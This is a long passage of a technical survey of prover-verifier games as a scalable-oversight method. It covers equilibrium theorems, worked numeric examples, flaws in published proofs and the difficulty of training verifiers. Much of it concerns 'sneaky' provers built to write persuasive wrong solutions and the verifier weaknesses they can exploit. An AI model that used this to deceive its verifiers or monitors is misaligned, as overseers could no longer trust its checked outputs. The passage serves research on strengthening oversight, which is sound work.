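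Letting the prover lead can work in some games. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a game in which the prover commits before its opponent, the estimator. Its soundness proof builds a good estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, which is possible only once the prover's strategy is fixed. The rewards also differ, so the prover doesn't gain by babbling as it does here.

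### When both commit at once

Two cells of the table are Nash equilibria. In one, the prover sends 7 as a factor of 91 and the verifier checks the division. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because babbling would raise the prover's loss to 4.61 and ignoring the message would raise the verifier's to 0.69.

The same is true if the prover sends 2 for both numbers and the verifier always answers 0.5. The prover gains nothing by sending honest messages, because the verifier ignores them. If the verifier alone starts checking, it finds that 2 divides neither number, so it confidently calls 91 prime and its loss rises from 0.69 to 2.31. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem, because neither player can adopt a protocol without the other.

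Their Theorem 3 therefore holds in only one direction. Every complete and sound pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players commit before the input appears, but some Nash equilibria aren't complete and sound.

In the example, moving to the good equilibrium would reduce the verifier's loss from 0.69 to 0.01 but raise the prover's from 0.69 to 2.31. The prover is already in the equilibrium that suits it best, so the term "coordination problem" can mislead by suggesting that both players would gain from the move.

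However, a small change in the verifier's behaviour can disrupt the bad equilibrium. Suppose the verifier answers 0.51 when the division works and 0.5 otherwise. The prover now does slightly better by sending 7 for 91, and once it does, the verifier gains by trusting successful divisions more. The verifier gains because the prover can't fake a successful division for 97, which has no divisors between 1 and 97. If the verifier couldn't check the messages, the prover could send the favoured message for both numbers, and the verifier would gain nothing by trusting it more. This argument doesn't settle whether gradient descent escapes the bad equilibrium in practice.

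### When the verifier commits first

If the verifier leads, it picks a column, and the prover responds with a row. A verifier that always answers 0.5 loses 0.69. If the verifier instead commits to checking the division, the prover's best response is to send 7 (or 13) for 91, and the verifier's loss falls to 0.01, the lowest that the cap allows. The verifier therefore commits to checking, although the prover would do better against a verifier that always answers 0.5.

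Theorem 2 of Anil and colleagues generalises this to any game in which the verifier commits first and the input appears later. The theorem assumes that the verifier chooses one rule from a fixed set or mixes several, and that the set contains a rule $v^*$ that is complete and sound without error. Under these assumptions, a pair of strategies is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it is a complete and sound proof system.

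For one direction, suppose $v^*$ is paired with a prover that convinces it of every true claim. The prover can't lower its loss, because that loss is already zero on the yes inputs and no message it sends on the no inputs would change the verdict. The verifier can't lower its loss either, since it is already zero, so the pair is an equilibrium.

For the other direction, suppose the verifier gives some weight to a rule that is incomplete or unsound. If the rule is incomplete, it rejects some yes input whatever message the prover sends, and the verifier incurs a loss whenever that input comes up. If the rule is unsound, some message makes it accept a no input. The prover has seen the verifier's commitment, so its best response is to send such a message, and the verifier again incurs a loss. Since the verifier could have committed to $v^*$ and had zero loss, its choice was not optimal, and the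 pair was not an equilibrium.

The last step fails in a simultaneous game, where the prover may go on babbling after the verifier switches to $v^*$.

Without a cap, the logarithmic loss causes a problem in one of the two good games if the prover commits before the input appears. The prover's loss is then an average that includes the no inputs, where a perfectly sound verifier gives yes a probability of zero. This makes the average infinite whatever the prover does, so sending useless messages for true claims doesn't increase its loss, even though the theorem needs it to send proofs. Anil and colleagues assume that best responses are unique, which excludes this tie. The cap in the example breaks the tie, because sending useless messages to a verifier that checks raises the prover's loss from 2.31 to 4.61. Letting the prover see the input before it commits also works. The tie shouldn't matter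 much with ordinary neural networks, since their usual output layer never gives a probability of exactly zero.

Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. That isn't true of games in general, since a leader may commit to a strategy when another would do better once the follower has moved. Here the verifier already has zero loss, so no other strategy would do better. Anil and colleagues rely on this fact in training. Calculating how the prover's best response would shift with every change to the verifier takes a lot of computation, so they look for a Nash equilibrium and then test whether it is one of the good ones. They do this by freezing the verifier and giving the prover more resources. Training the prover further corresponds to the game in which the prover commits before the input appears, and optimising a separate message for each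 input corresponds to the game in which it commits afterwards.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

On yes-or-no questions, the prover argues "yes" even when the answer is no, so the verifier sees false claims during training. On a mathematical word problem, the prover chooses its own answer, and a capable prover rewarded only for acceptance could solve the problem correctly every time. The verifier might then never see a persuasive wrong solution during training.

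Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, deal with this setting by giving the prover two roles. As the helpful prover, $h$, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, $s$, it should write incorrect ones that do. The verifier reads a problem $x$ and a solution $z$ and outputs a score $v(x, z)$ between 0 and 1. It doesn't know which role produced the solution. A solution counts as correct, written $c(x, z) = 1$, if its final answer matches the known answer, and otherwise $c(x, z) = 0$. The verifier's loss is

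$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\, c(x,h(x))\big)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\, c(x,s(x))\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ can be any loss that is zero when the score equals the correctness and positive otherwise.

The prover's reward is $r(v, q)$, where $q$ is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must meet two conditions, for all scores $v_1$ and $v_2$:

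- $r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0)$, so any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't.
- $r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1)$ whenever $v_1 > v_2$, so among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

Suppose the verifier gives a correct solution a score of 1 and a particular wrong solution a score of 0.4. The verifier is unsound, and the sneaky prover should expose this. If the reward is just the verifier's score, which breaks the first condition, the sneaky prover gets a higher reward by sending the correct solution. The verifier's loss stays at zero and the flaw goes uncorrected. If the reward is 1 for fitting the role and 0 otherwise, which breaks the second condition, every wrong solution gets the same reward, so the sneaky prover has no incentive to find the one that scores 0.4. When both conditions hold, the sneaky prover gets the highest reward by sending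 the most convincing wrong solution, which raises the verifier's loss above zero.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) gives the sneaky role a similar part in a simplified game. A generator sets a threshold for accepting evidence from a helpful searcher and a sneaky one. The game has a closed-form solution, in which the sneaky searcher helps determine the generator's threshold.

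Kirchner and colleagues analyze the game in which the verifier leads and the prover can use any deterministic function from problems to solutions. They prove in Theorem 1 that $(v^*, h^*, s^*)$ is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound. Completeness here means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of these solutions a score of 1. Soundness means the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of 0, whichever prover wrote it.

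If both properties hold, no player can gain by changing its strategy. The helpful prover already earns the maximum, $r(1, 1)$. The sneaky prover earns $r(0, 1)$, because every wrong solution scores 0 and a correct one would not fit its role. The verifier's loss is already zero.

The converse uses the two conditions. According to the proof, the verifier's loss is zero at an equilibrium. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution, by the first condition. If the verifier didn't fully accept one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, its loss would be positive. The remaining case is that some wrong solution $z$ has a score above 0. The sneaky prover can't be sending a wrong solution with a positive score, since the verifier's loss would then be positive, so it must be sending either a wrong solution that scores 0 or a correct one. Switching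 to $z$ would earn it more than the wrong solution, by the second condition, and more than the correct one, by the first. The sneaky prover therefore isn't giving its best response, so this can't be an equilibrium.

The theorem allows more general losses than that of Anil and colleagues, and it avoids the tie described above because the rewards are finite. But not all the rewards used in training meet its conditions. The one that Kirchner and colleagues found best for legibility compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role, and as a penalty if it doesn't. A solution that fits the role but scores slightly below average therefore gets −1, while one that doesn't fit and scores 0.3 above average gets only −0.3, which breaks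 the first condition. They chose this to put convincingness ahead of fitting the role. Another version gives the verifier's score to solutions that fit the role and −2 to all others. It meets both conditions as long as no score falls below −2, but training went worse with it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to this definition of completeness because it requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. A model may fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to others. In their game, a fixed solver produces the answers and a translator rewrites its solutions. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer. The sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and is told the right one so that it can avoid it. Completeness then requires only that the verifier accept the faithful translator's output whenever the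 solver's answer is correct. Kim and Lee prove a matching theorem, that the equilibria are exactly the cases with a faithful translator and a complete and sound verifier. But when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator, like the sneaky one, gets a higher reward if the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The theorem covers this case, but in training Kim and Lee penalise the faithful translator for scoring above average with a wrong answer.

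### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs compare the verifier's loss with zero, so they need a verifier that makes no errors. Anil and colleagues state this as an assumption. Kirchner and colleagues write that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is already known to be zero, but don't explain why. Kim and Lee, whose proof follows Kirchner and colleagues', explain that a perfect classifier would achieve zero loss. That is enough if the verifier can be any function, but for a network of limited size, the existence of a perfect classifier is a substantial assumption about the task.

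The composite-number example shows what can happen when the assumption fails. Suppose the verifier can divide only by one-digit numbers, and $N$ is 91 in 50% of cases, 143 in 45% and 97 in 5%. Since 143 = 11 × 13, the prover can't show this verifier that 143 is composite, so the verifier can't distinguish it from the prime 97. When $N$ is one of these two numbers, it is composite 90% of the time. The verifier minimises its average loss, at about 0.17, by answering 0.99 when it sees a working divisor and 0.9 when it doesn't. At equilibrium, it is 90% confident that 97 is composite. Answering 0.01 whenever there is no working divisor would be as sound as the cap allows, but it would raise the loss to about 2.08 because the verifier would be wrong about 143. When no error-free rule is available, minimising the average loss can favour an unsound verifier over a sound one. Hammond and Adam-Day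 show that the correspondence can also break when a valid proof system with some error does exist.

The proofs also assume that every input has a positive probability. Kirchner and colleagues state this in their appendix by restricting the set of problems to those that can occur. Anil and colleagues assume it implicitly, since a mistake on an input that never occurs doesn't affect an average. If $N$ is always 91 or 97, a verifier that can recognise 89 might accept any message for that prime and still be at equilibrium. A guarantee from a finite set of training problems therefore covers only those problems.

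Strictly, any positive probability of an input coming up is enough, because the theorems require the loss to be exactly zero, but training only gets the loss close to zero. With the cap of 0.99, an input that comes up once in a billion rounds adds at most five billionths to the average loss, even if a prover can fool the verifier on it every time. That difference is too small to notice while training a network.

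The prover has to find its best response, too. An unsound verifier has a positive loss only if the prover sends a message that makes it accept a false claim. For example, a verifier might check the division but also accept 1,000,003 as a divisor of anything. If the prover never tries that number, the verifier's measured loss is as low as a sound verifier's, so training doesn't correct the flaw. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss false proofs that are hard to find.

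The second theorem requires the prover to be able to implement any function from problems to solutions, because the proof improves a prover by changing its solution to one problem without changing the others. A neural network can't always do this, since changing its weights to improve one solution may worsen others. A language model might therefore be unable to improve on its current strategy even though the verifier would accept some wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues concede that their models don't match the assumption. Their definition of soundness is also narrower than the theorem's, covering only provers from the same model family as the helpful one. In this respect it resembles what cryptographers call an "argument".

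Confirming an equilibrium is also no easier than confirming soundness. Knowing that the sneaky prover has found its best response requires knowing that no wrong solution would score higher, and at zero loss this is the same as knowing that the verifier is sound. The theorems explain why the rewards favor a sound verifier, but they don't provide a way to test whether training has reached an equilibrium.

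### A verifier that doesn't need the prover

Neither theorem assumes that the verifier needs the prover's help. Kirchner and colleagues write that their verifier can't produce solutions by itself, but their theorem allows it to be any function. One such function solves the problem itself and accepts a solution if the final answers match. The proof relies on this perfect classifier. This verifier is complete and sound with any prover that gets every answer right, even one whose reasoning is gibberish, so the theorem doesn't guarantee legibility. Training a prover against it amounts to training only for correct answers, which made solutions harder for people to check in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments.

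Other equilibria are more useful. Kim and Lee point out that the verifier can be an imperfect classifier at equilibrium. It has to reject every wrong solution, but it can also reject correct ones, as long as it accepts those that the helpful prover sends. A weak verifier might accept only solutions written in small steps that it can follow, and the helpful prover would then have to write that way. Only a limit on what the verifier can compute, and not the theorem, favours this equilibrium over the other.

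Hammond and Adam-Day include the limit in their definition of a prover-verifier game. If the provers send random messages, even the best verifier's loss must be far above the lowest loss the players could achieve together. Any prover must be able to solve the problem if it decides the answer itself, and the provers' and verifiers' interests must at least partly conflict. The 91/97 example meets these conditions. With random numbers in place of the prover's messages, the verifier's loss is about 0.69, compared with 0.01 when the prover sends 7. If the verifier could recognise 97 as a prime, its loss would be 0.01 without any help, and the example would fail the first condition.

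The limit makes the zero-error assumption harder to satisfy. The verifier has to be too weak to find the answer but strong enough to check every true claim without a mistake. Anil and colleagues argue that this is easy to arrange for problems with a large search space. In the subset sum problem, for example, the question is whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. A small network could check a proposed selection by adding it up, even if it could not search all the possible selections. No comparable argument shows that a small verifier can check every solution written in ordinary language, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier that is too weak may be unable to check them even in principle.

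## Do the guarantees survive when the verifier may err and ask questions?

The verifier in Anil and colleagues' 2021 theorem reads a single message and never makes a mistake. The verifiers in the graph and sumcheck protocols ask questions and accept a small risk of error, which lets them check far more. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the theorem therefore covers only a weak kind of proof, and that its correspondence between equilibria and proof systems fails once the verifier may err. They propose a different game to restore that correspondence.

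### Why an error-free verifier needs no conversation

A verifier that makes no random choices gains nothing from asking questions, since the prover can send the whole exchange as one written proof. Its soundness error is also either 0 or 1, because when the prover follows a fixed rule too, the verifier either always accepts a given claim or always rejects it.

Letting the verifier toss coins doesn't help if the soundness error must be exactly zero. If a claim is true and the honest prover sometimes convinces the verifier, then at least one record of the verifier's coin tosses and the prover's replies ends in acceptance. The record is short because the verifier runs in polynomial time, and anyone can check it by running the verifier's program with those tosses and replies. If the claim is false, no such record exists, because even one would give some prover a chance of success. The record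 is therefore an ordinary written proof, and the problem is in NP.

This argument doesn't apply to the graph protocol because its soundness error isn't zero. In one possible record, the coin comes up heads, the verifier sends a shuffled copy of $G_0$, the prover answers 0, and the verifier accepts. The same record can occur when the graphs are isomorphic and the prover guesses correctly, so someone who reads it later can't conclude that the graphs are non-isomorphic. The verifier was convinced only because it knew that the prover had answered without seeing the coin.

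Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1987) proved that requiring perfect completeness, by contrast, excludes no problems, so the requirement of perfect soundness limits the 2021 theorem to NP. The theorem lets the verifier choose among several rules at random, but this adds no power because at equilibrium the verifier assigns zero probability to any rule that makes mistakes.

Allowing some soundness error while keeping the single message would help only a little. The resulting class is MA, in which Merlin (the prover) sends one proof and Arthur (the verifier) checks it using random choices. Researchers usually conjecture that MA equals NP. The graph protocol doesn't fit this format because its verifier must send the first message.

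The limit matters for Hammond and Adam-Day's running example of checking code. An input on which a program fails proves that the program has a bug. Proving that it has no bug, even just for inputs up to a certain length, requires showing that no such input exists. Like Arthur's seating problem, this is a negative claim with no known form of short written proof. A one-message game could train a prover to demonstrate bugs, but the prover's failure to find any would not prove the code correct.

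### When the lowest average error is unsound

Proposition 7 of Hammond and Adam-Day concerns the one-message game with the 2021 losses, when every available rule makes some mistakes. They call a proof system valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. The proposition states that being a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity, even when a valid system exists.

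The counterexample that Hammond and Adam-Day offer as proof doesn't work as printed. One row of a table contradicts the formula for the strategy it describes. The supposed equilibrium also isn't one, because the prover has another strategy that does better on one input and equally well on the rest. The version published at ICLR 2025 has the same mistakes. Two invented examples show that the conclusion is still correct.

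In the first, the verifier can check each claim with the prover's help. If the prover argues as well as possible for acceptance, the verifier's coin tosses lead it to the wrong verdict with probability 30% on each claim, true or false. The verifier could instead accept every claim. The table compares the two rules when 10% of claims are false.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
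| Completeness error | 0.3 | 0 |
| Soundness error | 0.3 | 1 |
| Sum of the two errors | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average error | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A verifier that accepts every claim is wrong only about the false ones, so its average error equals their share. If that share is below 30%, a verifier that minimises its average error does better by accepting everything than by checking. The valid system, in which the verifier checks, is therefore not an equilibrium. At equilibrium the verifier accepts every false claim, so its soundness error is 1.

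The 2021 game uses the logarithmic loss, which is infinite if the verifier is certain to accept a false claim, so the verifier would still check some claims. With 10% false claims, its loss is lowest if it accepts without checking two-thirds of the time and checks otherwise. This reduces its completeness error to 0.1 but raises its soundness error to about 0.77. The system is still valid, although the sum of the errors rises from 0.6 to about 0.87.

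The second example shows that the logarithmic loss can also favour an invalid system. Suppose that 60% of claims are true and have only an algebraic proof, 20% are true and have only a geometric proof, and 20% are false. The verifier can accept only correct algebraic proofs, accept only correct geometric proofs, accept everything, or mix these rules at random.

If the verifier tosses a fair coin to decide which kind of proof to check for, it never accepts a false claim and accepts each true claim half the time. The errors add up to 0.5, and the average loss is about 0.55. The verifier can halve this loss by tossing the coin to choose between checking for algebraic proofs and accepting everything, and no other mixture has a lower loss. But it then accepts false claims half the time and rejects claims with geometric proofs half the time, so the errors add up to 1 and the system isn't valid.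 Claims with algebraic proofs are so common that always accepting them reduces the average loss more than treating the other claims correctly would.

### Scoring the verifier on its worst cases

Hammond and Adam-Day's replacement game changes both the conversation and the losses. The prover and verifier take turns sending messages until the verifier gives its verdict. Let $c$ be the probability that the verifier rejects the true claim it rejects most often, and $s$ the probability that it accepts the false claim it accepts most often. The losses are

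$$L_v = c + s, \qquad L_p = c - s.$$

Both players do better when $c$ is low, but a high $s$ helps the prover and hurts the verifier. The share of false claims no longer matters. In the 30% example, the verifier's loss is 0.6 if it checks and 1 if it accepts everything.

The verifier's loss is the sum of its completeness and soundness errors, not just the larger of the two. A verifier with a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of 0.9 is more likely to accept a true claim, honestly argued, than a false one, so its verdict gives some information. A verifier that ignores the prover and tosses a coin has two errors of 0.5, and its verdict gives no information. The sum correctly ranks the first verifier as better (0.9 against 1), whereas the larger error alone would favor the coin toss (0.5 against 0.9).

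Scoring only the worst cases has two drawbacks. When 10% of claims are false, the verifier that checks makes three times as many mistakes as the one that accepts everything. The prover also gains nothing by arguing most true claims well, as long as the verifier accepts each of them at least as often as it accepts the hardest one.

Theorem 8 states that if the problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game. The theorem assumes much less than the 2021 result, which required a rule that makes no errors, but even this weaker assumption can fail. The verifier that could divide only by one-digit numbers could not distinguish the composite number 143 from the prime 97. If it accepts both with probability $a$, its completeness error is at least $1 - a$ and its soundness error is at least $a$,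 so the two errors sum to at least 1.

The equilibrium has to be approximate because many valid systems are not the best available. Let $m$ be the lowest total error of any valid system. A system whose total error is above $m$ but below 1 is still valid, although the verifier could do better. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore let the prover's loss exceed that of its best response by up to $1 - m$, and set the verifier's tolerance so that its loss must stay below 1. These tolerances can be large. If an error-free system exists, the prover's tolerance is 1, which is half the range of its possible losses (−1 to 1).

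To prove that a valid system is an equilibrium, Hammond and Adam-Day suppose that the prover could lower its loss by at least $1 - m$ by changing its strategy. Call the errors after the change $c'$ and $s'$. Then $c - s \geq c' - s' + 1 - m$. Because the system is sound, the change can't raise the verifier's acceptance of false claims above $s$, so $s' \leq s$. It follows that

$$c + s = (c - s) + 2s \;\geq\; (c' - s' + 1 - m) + 2s' = (c' + s') + 1 - m \;\geq\; 1.$$

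The last step holds because $c' + s'$ is at least $m$. But a valid system has $c + s < 1$, so the prover can't have had such an improvement. The argument assumes that the original prover already argues false claims as convincingly as any prover could.

The printed proof of this direction ends there, without checking whether the verifier would also keep its strategy. In Hammond and Adam-Day's definition, the verifier prepares for the worst response that the prover's tolerance allows, and the tolerance allows some very poor ones. Suppose an error-free system exists, so the tolerance is 1, and this verifier has a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of 0.3. One possible prover argues false claims as well as possible but argues one true claim so badly that the verifier rejects it 80% of the time. This prover's loss is 0.5, compared with −0.3 for the best response, so it is within the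 tolerance. The verifier's loss against it is 1.1, above the limit of 1. This valid system is therefore not an equilibrium by the theorem's definition.

The problem disappears if the prover always gives an exact best response. It then argues as convincingly as it can for every claim, true or false, so the verifier's loss is below 1 exactly when the verifier belongs to a valid system.

The proof that an approximate equilibrium is valid doesn't have this gap. It holds the verifier fixed and considers the responses within the prover's tolerance. Among those that get false claims accepted most often, it selects the one that argues true claims best. No prover can exceed this one's success rate on false claims, so that rate is the verifier's soundness error. If the soundness and completeness errors added up to 1 or more, the verifier's loss would be outside its tolerance and it would gain by switching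 to a better rule, so the sum must be below 1. Training depends on this half of the theorem because it means reaching an equilibrium would be enough to obtain a valid proof system.

### How much "valid" promises

A valid system can have a soundness error of 0.99 if its completeness error is 0. Some well-known protocols are even weaker in a single round. In *Lecture 12*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Gozon and Tian (2026) describe one for proving that the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The prover locks the colour of each vertex in its own box (in practice, it encrypts the colours). The verifier picks an edge at random, has the prover unlock the boxes at its two ends, and accepts if the colours differ. If no such colouring exists, at least one edge fails the test. But if the graph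 has 1,000 edges and only one fails, the verifier finds it with probability 1/1,000. The completeness error is 0 and the soundness error can be as high as 0.999.

About 4,600 rounds, each with newly locked boxes and a new random edge, reduce the soundness error to 1%. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) notes that such proofs have an explicit bound on their error. Theorem 8 gives no such bound for a trained verifier. Reaching an equilibrium would show that the verifier's error probabilities add up to less than 1, but not how much less.

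The number of repetitions depends on that margin. If both errors are 0.3, a majority vote over 31 independent runs gives the wrong verdict just under 1% of the time. If the verifier instead accepts the hardest true claim 55% of the time and the most deceptive false claim 50% of the time, reducing both errors to 1% takes about 2,200 runs. A simple majority would no longer work. The final verdict should be to accept only if the verifier accepts in more than about 52.5% of the runs, and choosing that cut-off requires knowing the two rates approximately.

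In another respect, validity is demanding, because it allows no exceptions. A system is invalid if its verifier always accepts even one false claim, however well it judges the rest. Yet a system can be valid even if its verifier accepts each false claim 90% of the time, as long as it always accepts true claims that the honest prover argues. This second verifier makes far more mistakes in a single run, but repetition can correct them.

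### What each protocol could check

Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols by the class of problems each can cover when the provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier runs in polynomial time.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Class | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game of 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | no |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | many | PSPACE | no |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | no |
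| Replacement game | 1 | 1 | many | PSPACE | no |
| Replacement game, two provers | 2 | 1 | many | NEXP | no |
| Replacement game, zero knowledge | 1 | 3 | many | PSPACE | yes |
| Both extensions together | 2 | 3 | many | NEXP | yes |

The verifier's verdict counts as one of the two rounds. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, a randomly picked prover, either helpful or unhelpful, shows the verifier one feature of the input. The verifier doesn't know which prover it has, and must classify the input or answer "not sure". In a debate, the two provers argue against each other.

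In the two-prover version of the replacement game, the provers share the same loss and can agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate during questioning. The verifier can therefore check their answers against each other. This extends the game to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have written proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Theorem 11 is the two-prover counterpart of Theorem 8. The provers count as a single player in it because they share a plan and a source of random numbers. Its proof follows the same steps as that of Theorem 8 and has the same gap.

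A proof is zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. In the colouring protocol, the prover randomly shuffles the three colours before each round, so the verifier sees only two different random colours. The zero-knowledge games add a second verifier, which tries to extract extra information from the prover, and a third player, which tries to imitate their conversation without the prover's help. If the imitation succeeds, the prover revealed no extra information. Theorem 12 establishes that the equilibria of the one-prover version are zero-knowledge proof systems, but not the converse.

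A class in the table describes what the best possible verifier could check, but training may not find it. In the standard protocol for PSPACE, the prover sends polynomial coefficients, and Gozon and Tian doubt that language models trained on ordinary text would produce proofs in that form. In their conference slides, Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that the equilibria are hard to reach because they are Stackelberg equilibria over worst-case losses. The players would have to adapt in the right order, and training would have to account for claims that may never appear in its data.

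## Why does neural training fall short of the guarantees?

The equilibrium theorems describe a game in which the prover has already found its best response and the verifier cannot improve its rule. Training only adjusts two sets of weights, step by step, on a limited set of examples. Every premise of the theorems can fail during training, and only some of these failures have a known remedy.

### Average error and the worst input

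Training minimises the average error on a dataset $D$, while soundness limits the error on the worst input. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which the first is enough for the second. Let $W(\sigma)$ be the highest error probability of a prover-verifier pair $\sigma$ on any input, and $W_D(\sigma)$ the highest on any example in $D$. Let $\sigma_D$ be the pair with the lowest average error on $D$. Their Proposition 9 needs two properties to hold, with high probability, once the dataset is large enough:

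- For every pair at once, $W$ exceeds $W_D$ by at most a small $\epsilon$.
- $W_D(\sigma_D)$ exceeds the lowest worst-case error that any pair achieves on $D$ by at most $\rho + \epsilon$.

Then $W(\sigma_D)$ is, with high probability, within $\rho + \epsilon$ of the lowest worst-case error that any pair could achieve.

The first property requires the dataset to contain something close to the worst input of every possible pair. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this property holds for problems in which the error changes only gradually between similar inputs. If the inputs are divided into small regions, a dataset with an example near every region must contain one close to the worst input. By their formula, a dataset needs about 9,900 examples for a 95% chance of covering 1,000 equally likely regions, and about $10^{32}$ examples for $2^{100}$ regions.

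Code has no such gradual change. In the paper's own dataset, the median bug differs from the working program by seven single-character edits, and a single edit can be enough to break a program. A verifier that accepts everything has an error of 0 on the working program and 1 on the faulty one. The property has to hold for this verifier too, so each region shrinks to a single program and the dataset has to include practically every program.

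The second property fails when flaws are rare. Hammond and Adam-Day derive it from the assumption that, for any pair, at least a share $\phi$ of inputs have an error within $\tau$ of the worst error, $W$. If $\phi$ is 1%, $\tau$ is 0.1 and $W$ is 1, their formula gives $\rho = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.991$, which is almost no limit. Their proof also contains a more useful inequality. The average error is at least $\phi(W - \tau)$, so $W$ is at most the average error divided by $\phi$, plus $\tau$. With an average error of 0.1%, the worst error is then at most 0.2. But this still assumes that no flaw affects fewer than 1% of inputs, and a prover trying to deceive the verifier needs to find only one rarer flaw.

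Proposition 10 instead gives the search for bad inputs to a third player, the adversary. The adversary picks one true claim and one false claim, and does better the more often the verifier misjudges them. The verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The approximate equilibria of this game match those of the replacement game with worst-case losses, because a perfect adversary picks the two claims that define those losses.

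The proof tolerates some error from the prover and the verifier but none from the adversary. If an adversary network misses the worst false claim, the verifier remains vulnerable to it. The adversary must also determine which claims are true, which for code means writing a new program and establishing whether it works. The proposition therefore replaces one hard search with another, though a trained adversary may still find flaws that a fixed dataset would not contain. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their graph experiments left out some of these more advanced methods.

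### Training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium

The theorems give their strongest guarantees for games in which the verifier leads, meaning it commits to a strategy first and the prover responds. Ordinary training updates each player as if the other's strategy were fixed, which suits a Nash equilibrium. This mismatch matters less if an error-free verifier exists, because every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is then also a Nash equilibrium, but the two can differ if every available verifier makes errors.

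In an invented example, the verifier chooses how lenient to be, $v$, and the prover chooses how far to exploit that leniency, $p$. The prover's loss is $(p - v)^2$, so its best choice is $p = v$. The verifier's loss is $(v - 2)^2 + p^2$. If the verifier treats $p$ as fixed, it chooses $v = 2$, the prover responds with $p = 2$, and the verifier's loss is 4. If it anticipates that $p$ will equal $v$, it chooses $v = 1$ and its loss is 2.

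To anticipate the prover, the verifier has to follow the total derivative of its loss:

$$\frac{dL_v}{dw_v} = \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial w_v} + \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial w_p}\,\frac{dw_p}{dw_v}, \qquad \frac{dw_p}{dw_v} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w_p^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w_p\,\partial w_v}.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second accounts for how the prover's best response shifts when the verifier changes. In the example, the second derivatives are 2 and −2, so $dw_p/dw_v = 1$, which is right because $p$ follows $v$ exactly.

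*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) combines this derivative with two learning speeds. The follower takes ordinary gradient steps. The leader updates along the total derivative, at a learning rate that shrinks toward zero relative to the follower's, so that the follower has time to get close to its best response. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier, as the leader, would learn slowly and the prover quickly.

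The guarantee is local, so it holds only if the players start near enough to a stable equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the leader can't do better by slightly changing its weights, but a much better verifier may exist elsewhere. For zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, Fiez and colleagues also prove that every stable resting point of their method is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. That result doesn't cover the prover-verifier game, which isn't zero-sum because the players have the same interest when the claim is true.

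The inverse in the formula is a serious obstacle for large models. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, has a row and a column for each of the prover's weights. For a prover with a billion weights, the matrix has $10^{18}$ entries, which take up about two million terabytes at two bytes each. Approximations can avoid storing the matrix, but they need many extra passes through the prover for each step of the verifier. The inverse may also not exist, since a large network usually has many weight settings that behave identically. Hammond and Adam-Day call the calculation intractable for large provers.

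Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a substitute that takes less computation because it replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate. The verifier's update then accounts for one gradient step by the prover instead of the prover's full best response. LOLA can fail to converge, but combining it with a related method gives local convergence to stable points.

Plain simultaneous gradient descent can also fail to converge. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and has loss $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ and has loss $-xy$. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but the players spiral away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from it after 1,000 steps as when they began. Fiez and colleagues report that their leader's update stopped such cycling in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from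 real ones.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis studied games in which one player minimises a smooth function that the other maximises, with constraints on their choices. They proved that finding even an approximate local equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general, which has no known polynomial-time method. No method can therefore be fast in every such game unless some widely held conjectures are false. They also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that any method using only the function's values and gradients must sometimes evaluate them exponentially many times. These results concern the hardest functions, and a particular prover-verifier game may be much easier.

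Finding the prover's best response is also hard. Suppose a verifier accepts a certain false claim if the prover's message makes a given logical formula true. The prover can fool it exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A fast general procedure for finding the best response, even on one input, would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

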